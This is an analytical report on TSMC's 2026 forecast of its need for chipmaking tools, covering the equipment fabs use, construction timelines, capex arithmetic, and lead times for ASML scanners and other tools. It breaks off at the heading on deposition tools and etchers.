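# TSMC's tool demand and the shortage of chipmaking equipment in 2026

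## What machines does a chip factory need, and how are they bought?

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest contract manufacturer of computer chips, which it makes to other companies' designs. Its factories, called fabs, use specialised production machines that the industry calls tools. These fabs make most of the processors that train and run AI systems. In September 2026 Cliff Hou, a senior vice president, said that TSMC's forecast need for tools had reached 1.9 times its estimate of the previous December, according to *TSMC "AI 수요 30년간 처음"…반도체 장비 수요 1.9배로* (박, 2026). Tools were already hard to get. The effect on the supply of AI chips depends on which machines a fab contains, who makes them, and how long it takes to go from ordering machines to producing finished wafers, the silicon discs on which a fab makes many chips at once.

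### Why AI companies depend on TSMC

When TSMC began in 1987, it promised never to sell chips under its own name, so that customers could share their designs without helping a competitor. According to its annual report, in 2025 it made 12,682 different products for 534 customers and had the capacity to process the equivalent of more than 17 million 12-inch wafers a year. TSMC put its share of the contract chipmaking market at 40%, up from 34% in 2024, using a broad definition that includes packaging, testing and every company that makes its own non-memory chips. Its share is far higher in the most advanced processors.

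TSMC makes Nvidia's H100 and H200, AMD's MI300 series and the custom AI chips of Google and Amazon on its advanced production lines (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC says advanced‑node capacity falls 'about three times short' of AI demand*, 2025). In October 2026 its chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that almost every AI company works with TSMC. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips but also PCs and ordinary servers, brought in 68% of third-quarter revenue (郑, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, 2026).

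TSMC's customers cannot easily switch to another chipmaker. Engineers design each chip for a particular manufacturing process, and each generation of process, or node, has its own rules. TSMC's recent nodes are N5, N3 and N2, its 5-, 3- and 2-nanometre generations. Lower numbers mark newer nodes, which fit more transistors into a given area. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei quoted a customer as saying that picking a chipmaker is not like buying milk from 7-Eleven. The customer has to learn the technology, try it on test chips, and then wait while the manufacturer prepares capacity and raises production. Wei estimated that the whole process takes about five years.

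### One wafer's route through the fab

A wafer arrives as a bare, polished disc, 300 millimetres across in any fab that makes advanced processors. The fab builds transistors on the wafer's surface and then stacks layers of metal wiring on top. To do this, it repeats the same short cycle of steps dozens of times.

The cycle usually starts with deposition, in which a tool lays a thin film over the whole wafer. In chemical vapour deposition, gases react at the wafer's surface and leave a solid film. In physical vapour deposition, charged particles knock atoms off a block of metal and the atoms settle on the wafer. Atomic layer deposition, used for the thinnest films, adds roughly one layer of atoms at a time.

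Lithography then marks out where the film should stay. A machine called a track coats the wafer with a light-sensitive layer called photoresist. A scanner then shines light onto the wafer using a mask, a master plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip. The scanner prints one small rectangle at a time until it has covered the wafer. Back in the track, a chemical developer washes away part of the photoresist and leaves a stencil. Most layers of a chip still use deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners, whose light has a wavelength of 193 or 248 nanometres. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, which work at 13.5 nanometres.

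Next, an etcher cuts the pattern into the film. It fills a chamber with plasma, an electrically charged gas, which eats away the material wherever the stencil leaves it bare. Cleaning tools then strip off the remaining resist and any stray particles, since a speck far too small to see can ruin a chip. At some layers, an ion implanter also fires atoms such as boron into the silicon to change how it conducts, or a polisher flattens the surface so that the next pattern prints in focus.

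Between these steps, inspection tools check the wafer for defects, and metrology tools measure line widths, film thickness and how well each layer lines up with the one beneath. Neither changes the wafer, but without them engineers would find a fault only weeks later, after it had ruined every wafer that followed the same route.

Once the wiring is complete, a tester presses fine contacts onto each chip, sends in electrical signals and records which chips respond correctly. Saws then cut the wafer into individual chips. An AI processor next goes through advanced packaging, which joins it with memory. In CoWoS, TSMC's main method for AI chips, bonding machines set the processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on an interposer, a thin base with far denser wiring than a circuit board can carry. The assembly goes onto a larger substrate, and testers check the finished package. A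 defective processor discovered only at this point can waste several good, expensive memory stacks, which is one reason to test at more than one stage.

| Step | Type of tool | Main makers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deposition | Chemical, physical and atomic layer deposition tools | Applied Materials and Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan), ASM International (Netherlands) |
| Coating and developing resist | Tracks | Tokyo Electron |
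| Lithography, finest layers | EUV scanners | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker |
| Lithography, other layers | DUV scanners | ASML, Nikon and Canon (Japan) |
| Etching | Plasma etchers | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials |
| Cleaning | Wet cleaning tools | Screen (Japan), Tokyo Electron, Lam Research |
| Implanting and polishing | Ion implanters, polishers | Applied Materials, Axcelis (US), Ebara (Japan) |
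| Inspection and measurement | Optical and electron-beam tools | KLA (US), Applied Materials, Hitachi High-Tech (Japan) |
| Packaging | Grinders, saws, bonders | Disco (Japan), Besi (Netherlands), ASMPT (Singapore) |
| Test | Testers | Advantest (Japan), Teradyne (US) |

Five companies (ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA) receive most of the money that chipmakers spend on wafer-processing tools. The market is less open in practice than it appears from the table, because engineers spend months tuning a production step to one maker's machine and would have to redo much of that work to use a rival's, even a good one.

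### Why the tools have to match

A typical fab has 1,200 tools and 1,500 pieces of utility equipment, according to Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works*. The largest new fabs have about 2,000 tools, according to a talk by Herbert Blaschitz of the fab builder Exyte, reported in Semiconductor Digest. A single tool costs from $10–20 million up to $400 million, according to *A phase-by-phase guide to semiconductor readiness* by ABM, a company that services fabs.

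Every wafer has to pass through every type of tool on its route, and an etcher cannot stand in for a scanner. Planners therefore work out, for each type, how many wafers a month it can support:

wafers per month = number of tools × passes one tool can handle in a month ÷ passes each wafer needs

The tool type that can support the fewest wafers a month sets the fab's output. For example, if an EUV scanner can handle 100,000 passes a month and each wafer needs 20, one scanner supports 5,000 wafers a month, and a fab planned for 25,000 needs five scanners. If only four arrive, output is limited to 20,000 and a fifth of the capacity of the fab's other equipment sits idle. Adding etchers would not raise output, because scanners are the binding constraint, the one input whose scarcity sets total output.

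This arithmetic doesn't depend on price, so a shortage of a comparatively cheap cleaning tool can hold up the line as much as a shortage of an expensive machine. The tool that limits output also changes over time. Wei told analysts in July 2026 that TSMC spends extra on "bottleneck tools" as they appear, sometimes in wafer production and sometimes in packaging and testing. Testers had run short because some customers' new products needed more of them. He said this is why TSMC states its budget for packaging, testing and mask-making only as a wide range.

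### Forecasts and orders

Buying starts with an estimate of demand. TSMC now begins planning with customers at least two to three years ahead, according to the text of an earnings call on the industry website SemiWiki, and checks their requests against its own view of the whole market rather than simply adding them up. Wei said in July that chief executives are paid to be aggressive, so even if each customer is honest, "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC also checks how far its customers' customers have got with their data centres, including the buildings and racks, so that its chips do not end up in storage.

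TSMC uses expected demand to estimate how many tools of each type it will need. It did this at the end of 2025 and planned its 2026 purchases around the result, according to 东方财富网's *台积电：同时盖20座晶圆厂也不够应付AI需求* (2026). Hou's multiple is a measure of this internal estimate, the tool forecast.

Large chipmakers share their forecasts with toolmakers well before they place orders, and TSMC says it does so in good years and bad. The toolmaker can then reserve production slots and buy parts that take a long time to arrive. The forecast is normally not binding, so a toolmaker that expands capacity in response risks the buyer changing its mind. The firm purchase order comes later and fixes the model, price and delivery date, often with a deposit. A small buyer has less to offer at the forecast stage, because its plans alone seldom justify a larger production line.

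Lead time is the wait between placing an order and receiving the tool. It can be a few months for a simpler machine and well over a year for an EUV scanner. Backlog is the orders a toolmaker has accepted but not yet delivered. A larger backlog generally means a longer lead time. For example, a company with 60 machines in its backlog that ships five a month will need about a year to reach a new order, unless it speeds up or moves that order ahead of others.

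Capital expenditure, or capex, is the money a company spends on buildings and equipment. TSMC's 2026 budget, as of July, was $60–64 billion. About 70–80% of that was for advanced manufacturing processes, about 10% for specialty ones, and the remaining 10–20% for packaging, testing, mask-making and other items. Capex is counted when the money is paid, so a tool ordered this year for delivery next year falls mostly into next year's figure. Tools make up most of the cost of a new fab. Blaschitz put the cost of a big fab at more than $20 billion, including $4–6 billion for the building.

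### From building site to finished wafers

Builders of a new fab start with the shell, which includes heavy floors that damp vibration and a plant for ultra-pure water. Inside it, they fit out the cleanroom, the dust-free space where the tools will stand. Crews then move each tool in from the loading dock, set it in place and connect it to power, gases, water, chemicals and exhaust. Blaschitz's average of 50 connections per tool would mean 100,000 connections for 2,000 tools. In *Tooling up the CHIPS Act*, a piece for the consultancy Deloitte, Hamling stresses that a new fab has to do this for hundreds of tools at once. Engineers then qualify each tool by running trial wafers until it gives the required result every time. Production starts small, with many faulty chips on the early wafers, and rises over months as engineers trace the causes and raise the yield, the share of chips that work.

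Good figures for the separate stages are hard to find because chipmakers rarely publish them. Supplyics' *2026 Semiconductor Fab Construction Timeline and Global Capacity Utilization Analysis* has the fullest breakdown, but it comes from a website for buyers of electronic parts and deserves only moderate trust. iFactory's *Semiconductor Fab Greenfield Planning*, from a software vendor, gives a shorter time for installing tools. Wei gives a rule of thumb for the whole process in TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

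| Stage | Typical duration | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning with customers | Starts at least 2–3 years ahead | SemiWiki |
| Building shell | 12–18 months | Supplyics |
| Cleanroom | 9–12 months | Supplyics |
| Tool installation and qualification | 12–15 months | Supplyics |
| | 6–12 months | iFactory |
| Rising production | 6–12 months | Supplyics |
| | 1–2 years | TSMC |
| Building a fab, all stages before production rises | 2–3 years | TSMC |

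If done one after another, the Supplyics stages from shell to full production take 39 to 57 months. Wei's two figures add up to three to five years, so the totals agree well even if the individual rows are rough. Builders overlap the stages where they can. They must have done so for the very large Taiwanese fab that Blaschitz described, which went up in about 20 months. The American figure was 38 months from permits and design to the first wafers, and the European figure was 34. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* attributes the American delay to slow permits and the lack of round-the-clock construction. Blaschitz gave more weight to experience, saying that Taiwanese crews build fabs so often that they can work from drawings with half the detail missing.

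Chipmakers order tools while the building is still going up, because waiting until the cleanroom was finished would leave it empty for the whole lead time. An expensive cleanroom can still sit unused if the tools arrive late, or the tools can sit in crates if construction falls behind.

TSMC's second fab in Arizona shows how long the last stage can take, from finished building to volume production. Construction was complete by April 2026, when TSMC expected volume production in the second half of 2027. In October the company was still installing equipment and had narrowed the date to the third quarter of 2027, according to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*. Even on that schedule, volume production would start more than fourteen months after the building was finished.

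## What had nearly doubled, and why did spending not double too?

Cliff Hou, TSMC's deputy co-chief operating officer and chair of the Taiwan Semiconductor Industry Association, gave the figure of 1.9 on 2 September 2026 at Semicon Taiwan, a chip industry trade show in Taipei. He was discussing how the whole Taiwanese industry could keep up with AI, and used TSMC's tool forecast as an example. *AI需求增速30年未見！台積電設備需求半年暴增90％* (林, 2026), in the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times, gives the plainest account. If the estimate TSMC made at the end of 2025 of its need for tools counts as 1, its estimate was 1.5 a quarter later and 1.9 by July.

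Hou does not give a number of machines or a sum of money in any of the published accounts. The multiple therefore shows how far TSMC revised its estimate, but not the size of the original estimate.

The multiple also refers to the forecast need for new tools, though it is easy to mistake for a doubling in demand for chips. The Central News Agency's report, in Newtalk's *台積電：AI需求成長迅猛是30年未見 全球20座廠同時推進* (2026), opens by saying that demand had almost doubled in six months. But a fab keeps its tools for years, so most new tools go towards added capacity. If a chipmaker with capacity for 100 wafers plans to add 10, then finds that it needs to add 19, its need for new tools rises to 1.9 times the old estimate, but its planned capacity rises only 8%, from 110 to 119. TSMC's capacity has historically grown by a mid- to high-single-digit percentage a year, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화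 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*, so a modest change in its growth plan produces a large percentage change in the tool forecast.

### Conflicting reports of the talk

Reporters disagreed about the value after the first quarter. 林 and the Central News Agency both reported 1.5. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC fab equipment demand nearly doubles in six months*, published the next day, also gives 1.5, but it draws on the agency's English service, so it adds little independent support. The Korean report by 박, which cites Bloomberg and Taiwanese media, gives 1.25. The 1.5 figure is better supported because two Taiwanese news organisations that covered the event agree on it, but the correct value remains uncertain without a transcript.

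The timing of the increase depends on which figure is used. With 1.5, more than half of the increase had happened by the end of March, and the estimate rose another 27% by July. With 1.25, most of the increase came in the second quarter, when the estimate rose 52%.

Accounts of the building programme differ more widely. According to 林 and Newtalk, TSMC was building 13 plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad, or 18 or 19 in all. The Taipei Times reported 25 fabs and packaging plants, also with 13 in Taiwan, which would put 12 abroad. IntelliNews' *Taiwan's TSMC building 25 chip and packaging plants this year* (2026) repeats the 25, citing the Taipei Times. Both counts appeared again in October, in 张's account of TSMC's earnings call. In the summary, C.C. Wei speaks of nearly 25 projects, but in the transcript below it he speaks of nearly 20 plants, with 13 in Taiwan and five or six abroad.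 The lower count is more likely to be right because it is the only one that matches its own breakdown. The higher one may include extensions to existing plants, but nobody has explained it.

Not all of these plants need tools yet. In July, Wei told analysts that TSMC would build the 13 Taiwanese plants "over the next several years", whereas Hou described them as all under construction at once. The comparison with the past is also imprecise. Hou said TSMC used to build four or five plants at a time, which the Taipei Times reported as "five or six factories a year". The two measures differ because a plant takes more than a year to build. In May 2025, a TSMC executive said the company had averaged five plants a year from 2021 to 2024 and planned nine for 2025, according to the Taipei Times (2025). The current 18 or 19 is about double those nine, whereas the newspaper's later report described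 a fivefold acceleration.

The most consequential discrepancy concerns TSMC's capex budget. The Taipei Times reported Hou as saying that TSMC had raised it twice in six months, by about 90% in all. TSMC did raise it twice, in April and July, but by much less. A 90% increase on the January guidance would have produced a budget of $99–106 billion, but the guidance on the day of the talk was $60–64 billion. If the starting point was instead an unpublished estimate from December, that estimate must have been about $33 billion for a 90% rise to reach $62 billion, the midpoint of the guidance. TSMC spent well above that in 2025, at $40.9 billion. The newspaper seems to have applied Hou's percentage for tools to the budget.

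| Report | What had risen to 1.9 times the estimate | After the first quarter | Plants under construction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 林 | Need for tools, no period given | 1.5 | Nearly 20 |
| Newtalk | Tools to buy in 2026 | 1.5 | Nearly 20 |
| Tom's Hardware | Number of tools to buy over the following year | 1.5 | No figure |
| 박 | Quarterly tool purchases | 1.25 | 18–19 |
| Taipei Times | Capex | No figure | 25 |

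### What Hou left undefined

The reports also disagree about the period the forecast covers. According to Newtalk, Hou was describing the equipment TSMC needed to buy in 2026 to satisfy its customers. According to Tom's Hardware, the forecast covered the following year, which also means 2026 if TSMC fixed the period in late 2025. But if the period moves forward with each revision, the July figure covers mid-2026 to mid-2027, and Hou was comparing two different periods.

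In 박's account, as in Caixin Global's *Business Brief (Sept. 3)* (2026), the forecast is for quarterly purchases. The increase for the full year would then be smaller, because the first months had already gone by. If TSMC had planned to buy one unit of tools in each quarter of 2026 but instead bought 1, 1.5, 1.9 and 1.9, it would have bought 6.3 units over the year rather than 4, or about 1.6 times the plan. With 1.25 in the second quarter, the total would be about 1.5 times the plan. Alternatively, someone may have misheard a forecast that TSMC revises every quarter as a forecast of what it buys every quarter.

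Hou also did not say whether he was counting machines or dollars. Tom's Hardware interprets the figure as a number of tools. If he meant dollars, price rises account for some of the increase. With tools 10% more expensive, spending 1.9 times as much buys only 1.73 times as many.

Finally, a company can need more tools than it is able to order. As Newtalk worded it, TSMC was estimating what it had to buy to meet its customers' demand, and Hou added that even the current building programme could not meet that demand. An estimate of need can rise as fast as customers' requests, but orders depend on what toolmakers agree to supply.

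### How much the budget rose

TSMC publishes its capex guidance every quarter, so the spending side of the comparison is clear. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held on 15 January, chief financial officer Wendell Huang announced a budget of $52–56 billion for 2026. In April he said he expected spending to be towards the top of that range, and in July he raised the range to $60–64 billion. TSMC kept that range on 15 October, when it raised its forecast for sales growth to 44%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

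| Date in 2026 | Capex guidance | Relative to January's midpoint | Tool forecast (late 2025 = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | $52–56 billion | 1 | 1 |
| April | Towards $56 billion | Up to 1.04 | 1.5 or 1.25 |
| July | $60–64 billion | 1.15 | 1.9 |
| October | $60–64 billion | 1.15 | No new figure |

The midpoint of TSMC's spending plan rose about 15%, from $54 billion to $62 billion. The April row is the strangest because, if the tool forecast had already risen by half by then, TSMC responded by adding no more than 4% to the plan.

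TSMC's January budget was already about a third more than it had spent in 2025, and its 2025 spending was up from $29.8 billion in 2024. The late-2025 tool forecast was therefore part of a plan for rapid expansion, and the rest of the increase came on top of that.

When an analyst asked what had changed since the start of the year, Wei said the most important reason for the July increase was that demand kept growing and customers were pressing for capacity. He also cited inflation. "Now we buy the tools with inflation price," he said, without giving a percentage. Part of the extra $8 billion therefore pays for the same machines at higher prices, which leaves even less for additional ones.

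### If spending had followed the forecast

A rough calculation shows the size of the gap. TSMC divides its budget by type of technology, not between tools and buildings, so the share that goes to tools has to be an assumption. Herbert Blaschitz's cost figures for a big fab suggest that 70% is reasonable. If tool prices and all other spending stay the same:

new capex = old capex × (share not spent on tools + share spent on tools × 1.9)

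The $54 billion plan includes $37.8 billion for tools and $16.2 billion for everything else. Buying 1.9 times as many tools would raise tool spending to $71.8 billion and total capex to $88 billion. That is $26 billion more than the midpoint of TSMC's actual guidance.

The result does not depend much on the share of the budget assumed to go to tools. Capex would reach $83 billion at 60% and $93 billion at 80%. Reading Hou's figure as quarterly lowers the estimate more, because full-year purchases would then be only 1.5 to 1.6 times the plan. Capex would still be $73–76 billion, at least $9 billion above the top of the guidance.

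Higher prices widen the gap if Hou was counting machines. A 5% increase in the price of every tool would add $3.6 billion to the $88 billion. If he was counting dollars, his multiple already includes the higher prices, and the gap stays at $26 billion.

If TSMC kept its other spending at $16.2 billion, the July guidance would leave $45.8 billion for tools. That would buy 1.21 times as many tools as originally planned at January's prices, 1.15 times as many if prices rose 5%, and 1.10 times as many if they rose 10%. On these assumptions, the 2026 budget covers 10–20% more tools, while TSMC's estimate of what it needed had risen by 90%.

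### Where the rest could have gone

Tom's Hardware remarked that the number of tools did not seem proportional to their cost. Some of the growth is probably in cheaper equipment, such as the testers that had run short. TSMC is also converting N5 production lines to N3, which may require a few extra machines instead of a whole new set.

But this could explain the entire gap only if the additional tools were very cheap. At average prices, 90% more tools would cost an extra $34 billion. TSMC added only $8 billion, so the average additional tool could cost no more than 24% as much as the average tool in the original plan, even before inflation. The published budget does not rule out a shift towards cheaper equipment. The share for packaging, testing and similar items was 10–20% in both January and July, so spending on them could have grown from $5.4 billion to $12.4 billion.

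The most advanced production lines raise the average cost. Huang said in January that capacity for 1,000 wafers a month costs substantially more at N2 than at N3, partly because the tools are more expensive, and that the next generation, A14, will cost even more. TSMC is putting most of its money into advanced processes, so the overall mix is unlikely to be cheap enough to explain the gap.

A shift in TSMC's budget from construction to tools cannot explain much of the difference. Even if all of the $62 billion had gone to tools, it would have fallen short of the $71.8 billion in the example. TSMC also has nearly 20 plants under way, so it is probably spending more on buildings.

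The timing of construction may also matter. A company that starts many plants at once pays for foundations and cleanrooms this year and for most of the machines later. TSMC is also short of experienced construction workers, according to Caixin Global. If a cleanroom is late, TSMC has little reason to accept the tools for it, and some of the spending on them would move to the following year.

The lag between order and payment could reconcile Newtalk's wording with the budget. The tools that TSMC needed to "buy" in 2026 might be the ones it needed to order that year, with much of the payment due in 2027 or later.

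TSMC's building schedule fits this explanation fairly well, because much of the equipment for its planned expansion would arrive after 2026. In January the company had not chosen a technology for its second fab in Japan. By April it had chosen N3, with production due in 2028. The extra $100 billion it announced for Arizona in July will pay for at least four more plants, with no fixed timetable. In October, TSMC added another N3 fab in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, for the first half of 2028, and said that annual capacity for the N2 family would more than double in 2027. The N3 fab in Tainan that TSMC announced in April is an exception. It is due to start volume production in the first half of 2027, so many of its tools need to be in place by the end of 2026.

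TSMC is also approving money faster than it is spending it. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC approves US$29.44 billion capital budget for expansion* (2026) reports that on 11 August the board approved about $29.4 billion for long-term capacity plans, including installing advanced production lines. That is about as much as TSMC spent in the second and third quarters combined. Such approvals cover buildings as well as tools and have no published payment dates, so this one shows only that large commitments were building up.

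TSMC may have been unable to get all the tools it wanted. In April, Wei said the company was trying "to speed it up and pull in all the equipment as we can", but supply was still very tight. In June he listed equipment among the bottlenecks, alongside power, chip capacity and upstream suppliers (Chen, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand is straining entire supply chain, not just chipmakers*). In July Huang foresaw no bottlenecks in TSMC's expansion plans, but in October he acknowledged that tool supply was tight. If TSMC wanted 1.9 times as many tools and its suppliers could deliver only 1.1 or 1.2 times as many in 2026, its budget would look very much like the actual one.

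Capex figures alone cannot distinguish this explanation from the previous one, because a tool is missing from 2026 spending whether TSMC scheduled it for 2027 from the start or wanted it in 2026 but could not get it. The difference matters for AI chips, because only in the second case was output lower than TSMC wanted. Wei's efforts to pull deliveries forward suggest that TSMC wanted at least some of the tools in 2026 but could not get them, though the number is unknown.

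Of the four explanations, only late payment and short supply are large enough to account for most of a $26 billion gap. A cheaper mix may explain a few billion of it. It is also possible that the gap was never this large, because Hou's figure covered a period that ran well into 2027 and should not have been compared with the 2026 budget. In that case, the additional spending would still fall in 2027.

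### What analysts expect for 2027

If spending has only been postponed, it should appear in later budgets. TSMC has given no figure for 2027, and Huang said in October that it was too early for one. He repeated that total capex for 2026–2028 would be significantly higher than the $101 billion spent in the previous three years. That forecast should be easy to meet, because the $62 billion planned for 2026 is already more than 60% of the earlier total.

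According to Bloomberg figures that 张 reported in October, analysts' average forecast for TSMC's 2027 capex was $75 billion, with Goldman Sachs at $85 billion and UBS at $90 billion. These are increases of 21%, 37% and 45% on the midpoint for 2026. Morningstar, an investment research company, raised its capex forecasts for 2026–2030 by an average of 22% after TSMC's July announcement. The 2026 midpoint had risen by only 15%, so Morningstar probably raised its forecasts for later years by more.

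The $88 billion in the worked example lies between the Goldman and UBS forecasts. If spending on everything except tools stays at $16.2 billion and tool prices do not change, spending at the average forecast would buy 1.6 times as many tools as the original 2026 plan, compared with 1.8 times at Goldman's forecast and just under 2 times at UBS's. So on the average forecast, TSMC would still be buying tools at less than 1.9 times the original rate in 2027. Inflation and higher construction spending would lower all three multiples.

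The forecasts are consistent with postponed spending but weak evidence for it. Analysts would have expected a growing company to spend more in 2027 anyway, and they draw on the same public statements by TSMC. Their estimates must also account for how much toolmakers can deliver. ASML expects its current capacity plans to leave some demand unmet in 2027 and 2028, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Keeps 2026 Spending Plan at Up to $64 Billion* (2026).

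### What the fourth quarter has to reach

TSMC spent $11.1 billion in the first quarter, according to its April call, and $15.7 billion in the second. Spending fell to $13.8 billion in the third, just after the tool forecast had reached 1.9. Payments for large machines are uneven, so one weaker quarter means little, but the drop shows that spending follows the forecast only loosely in the short run.

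| Quarter of 2026 | Capex | Total for the year so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | $11.1 billion | $11.1 billion |
| Second | $15.7 billion | $26.8 billion |
| Third | $13.8 billion | $40.6 billion |
| Fourth, to meet the guidance | $19.4–23.4 billion | $60–64 billion |

TSMC spent almost as much in the first nine months of 2026 as in all of 2025. To reach the bottom of its spending range for the year, it needs to spend $19.4 billion in the fourth quarter, 24% more than in the second quarter, its highest so far this year. Reaching the midpoint requires $21.4 billion, 55% more than it spent in the third quarter.

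Huang reaffirmed the range two weeks into the fourth quarter, when TSMC must have had a good idea of which tools would soon arrive and which bills would soon be due. A jump of this size is therefore plausible, and it would be consistent with late deliveries during the year. If the total falls short of $60 billion, some payments will have moved into 2027, but the cause could be late tools, late buildings, late invoices or a combination of these. To reach the worked example's $88 billion in 2026, TSMC would have to spend $47 billion in the fourth quarter, more than it spent in all of 2025.

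## Which tools are scarce?

Late or missing tools are one of the likelier reasons TSMC's spending rose so much less than its tool forecast. The type of tool matters because a fab without enough scanners and a packaging plant without enough testers lose output at different points and recover at different speeds. Three companies have named particular equipment themselves: ASML named scanners, TSMC named testers, and the Taiwanese company Unimicron named the machines that make substrates, the boards under packaged chips. Most of the evidence on deposition, etching, inspection and packaging tools comes from the trade press, and much of it goes back to one newspaper article.

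### How long the waits have become

ETNews, a South Korean electronics newspaper, published that article in July 2026. According to a Chinese summary, JRJ's *消息称五大半导体制造设备供应商主要产品交付周期已延长50~100%* (2026), the main products of Applied Materials, ASML, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA were taking 50–100% longer to arrive. A machine that used to take six months might now take a year. Delivery times at a smaller Korean company that supplies TSMC and the American memory maker Micron had risen from three or four months to six to eight. An industry insider told ETNews that even toolmakers that had prepared extra capacity were using all of it, while those that had not were persistently late.

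Other outlets soon carried the same numbers. *Fabrikausrüstung* (Rißka) links to ETNews directly, and *半导体设备交期翻倍，一石激起千层浪* (俊熹, 2026) gives the same range for the same five companies. *Samsung, SK Hynix race to secure chipmaking tools* (Chen, 2026), in the Taiwanese trade newspaper DIGITIMES, also reports that delivery times for key tools have as much as doubled. These reports probably all draw on ETNews and so don't independently confirm its numbers.

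Rißka cites a Chinese report of longer lead times, now 18 to 24 months for wafer-processing tools. *Chinese Chip Toolmakers Post 400% Profit Surge* (2026), published on the same day in August, also relies on Chinese media and gives lead times of up to 24 months for the leading Western, Korean and Japanese suppliers. Both articles suggest that Chinese toolmakers could win customers by delivering sooner, so their Chinese sources may have picked the worst cases. Chinese chipmakers may also wait longer than TSMC for foreign machines because of export restrictions.

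If the Chinese estimate held for the whole industry, waits would be as long as in the last shortage. Rißka recalls that toolmakers warned of waits of up to two years in 2021. ifeng's *6个月变1年！五大设备商交期翻倍* (2026) attributes the delays of 2021–2022 to disrupted transport and the current ones mainly to surging AI demand.

Lead times can grow even when toolmakers ship more machines than ever, if orders come in faster than machines ship. A company that ships 10 machines a month with a six-month wait has a backlog of 60. If it raises output to 12 a month and the wait still doubles to a year, its backlog has grown to 144, 2.4 times what it was.

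A longer wait for tools need not delay a new fab. The building takes two to three years, so a chipmaker that knows what it needs can order tools a year ahead and still have them when the cleanroom is ready. TSMC's problem was that its needs changed so quickly. With a six-month lead time, it could have ordered a tool for December 2026 as late as June, when its tool forecast was already close to 1.9 times the original estimate. With a twelve-month lead time, it would have had to order in December 2025, when the forecast was still at the original estimate. Much of the equipment TSMC found it needed during 2026 would then have arrived too late for that year, unless a toolmaker moved the order forward.

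By September the delays had spread to the toolmakers' suppliers. Wang (2026), in *Chip equipment makers face waits of up to 40 months*, reported shortages of specialised components. Toolmakers wait up to 40 months for a part, but a chipmaker's wait for the finished tool can be much shorter because toolmakers hold stocks and order parts in advance. A few days later, DIGITIMES's *Weekly news roundup* (2026) listed equipment shortages among the problems that could slow the expansion of chipmaking capacity.

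### EUV scanners

EUV scanners print the densest layers of an AI processor, including the transistors and the finest wires that connect them. Memory makers also use EUV for some layers of the chips in HBM. TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron and Intel therefore all depend on the output of one company, ASML.

In July, ASML (2026) estimated its capacity for the year at about 65 low-NA EUV scanners, the standard type. It planned to raise capacity by 30% for 2027, to about 85, and was studying another 30% increase for 2028. If the second increase builds on the first, capacity would reach about 110.

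Three months later, ASML said that even this planned capacity would fall short of customers' demand in both 2027 and 2028, according to *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026). *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (Evertiq, 2026) reports that capacity will "not fully meet" demand, which could mean a shortfall of a few machines or of dozens. Customers also keep raising their forecasts of how many machines they will need, according to *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026). TSMC's tool forecast rose repeatedly too.

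ASML's warning is strong evidence because ASML is the only maker of EUV scanners. It benefits when investors believe demand is high, but it is also preparing to expand, which would be expensive if the demand did not appear. However, the warning covers 2027 and 2028, so it does not show that TSMC lacked EUV scanners in 2026.

An EUV scanner takes well over a year to arrive even in normal times. Some of ASML's customers already want to place orders for 2029 and 2030, according to trend.at's *ASML erzielt Rekordumsatz im dritten Quartal* (2026). An order placed in mid-October 2026 for delivery in 2029 would be at least 26 months ahead. ASML might be able to deliver some machines sooner, so this is not a lead time in the usual sense, but the requests suggest that these customers expect the shortage to last.

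ASML also sells a newer type of EUV machine, called high-NA. NA stands for numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. A higher NA allows finer patterns, but the newer machines print only half as much area in one exposure, which is a drawback for large AI processors. On TSMC's July earnings call, C.C. Wei said that TSMC was still weighing the machines' cost and maturity. The supply of low-NA machines therefore matters more for TSMC's current expansion.

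Every scanner also needs a track to handle the photoresist, so a missing track can leave a finished scanner idle. Tokyo Electron makes most tracks and is one of the five companies in the ETNews report, but the report does not show whether tracks were among the company's late products.

### DUV scanners

Fabs print the finer layers that do not need EUV with immersion scanners, which are DUV machines that shine 193-nanometre light through a film of water between the lens and the wafer. The water lets the scanner print finer lines than it could through air. ASML makes most immersion scanners, and Nikon is its only established rival.

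ASML said in July that it could make about 130 immersion scanners in 2026, twice its EUV capacity. As with EUV, it planned to increase capacity by 30% in 2027 and might do so again in 2028, which would bring it to about 170 machines in 2027 and 220 in 2028. The October warning about planned capacity presumably applies to immersion scanners too, though it is less clear how the shortfall is split between immersion and EUV.

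A shortage of EUV scanners can increase demand for immersion scanners. A chipmaker can print some fine layers without EUV by splitting the pattern across two or more immersion exposures. Each exposure requires a separate pass through the scanner, and the extra patterning adds deposition and etching steps. TSMC could not make this change quickly on an existing process, because it would have to redesign and requalify the affected steps.

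Simpler DUV machines, such as the 248-nanometre scanners that ASML, Nikon and Canon all sell, seem less likely to be scarce. ASML's expansion plan in July covered only EUV and immersion. Older production lines rely heavily on the simpler machines, and Wei said in July that demand for most chips from those lines was "not that strong". The exceptions he named were image sensors and power management chips, which AI data centres need in large numbers. This evidence is indirect, and new advanced fabs also need some of the simpler scanners.

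ASML has given no lead time in months for either immersion or EUV scanners. The ETNews range of 1.5 to 2 times the usual wait includes ASML but does not give separate figures for its products.

### Deposition tools and etchers

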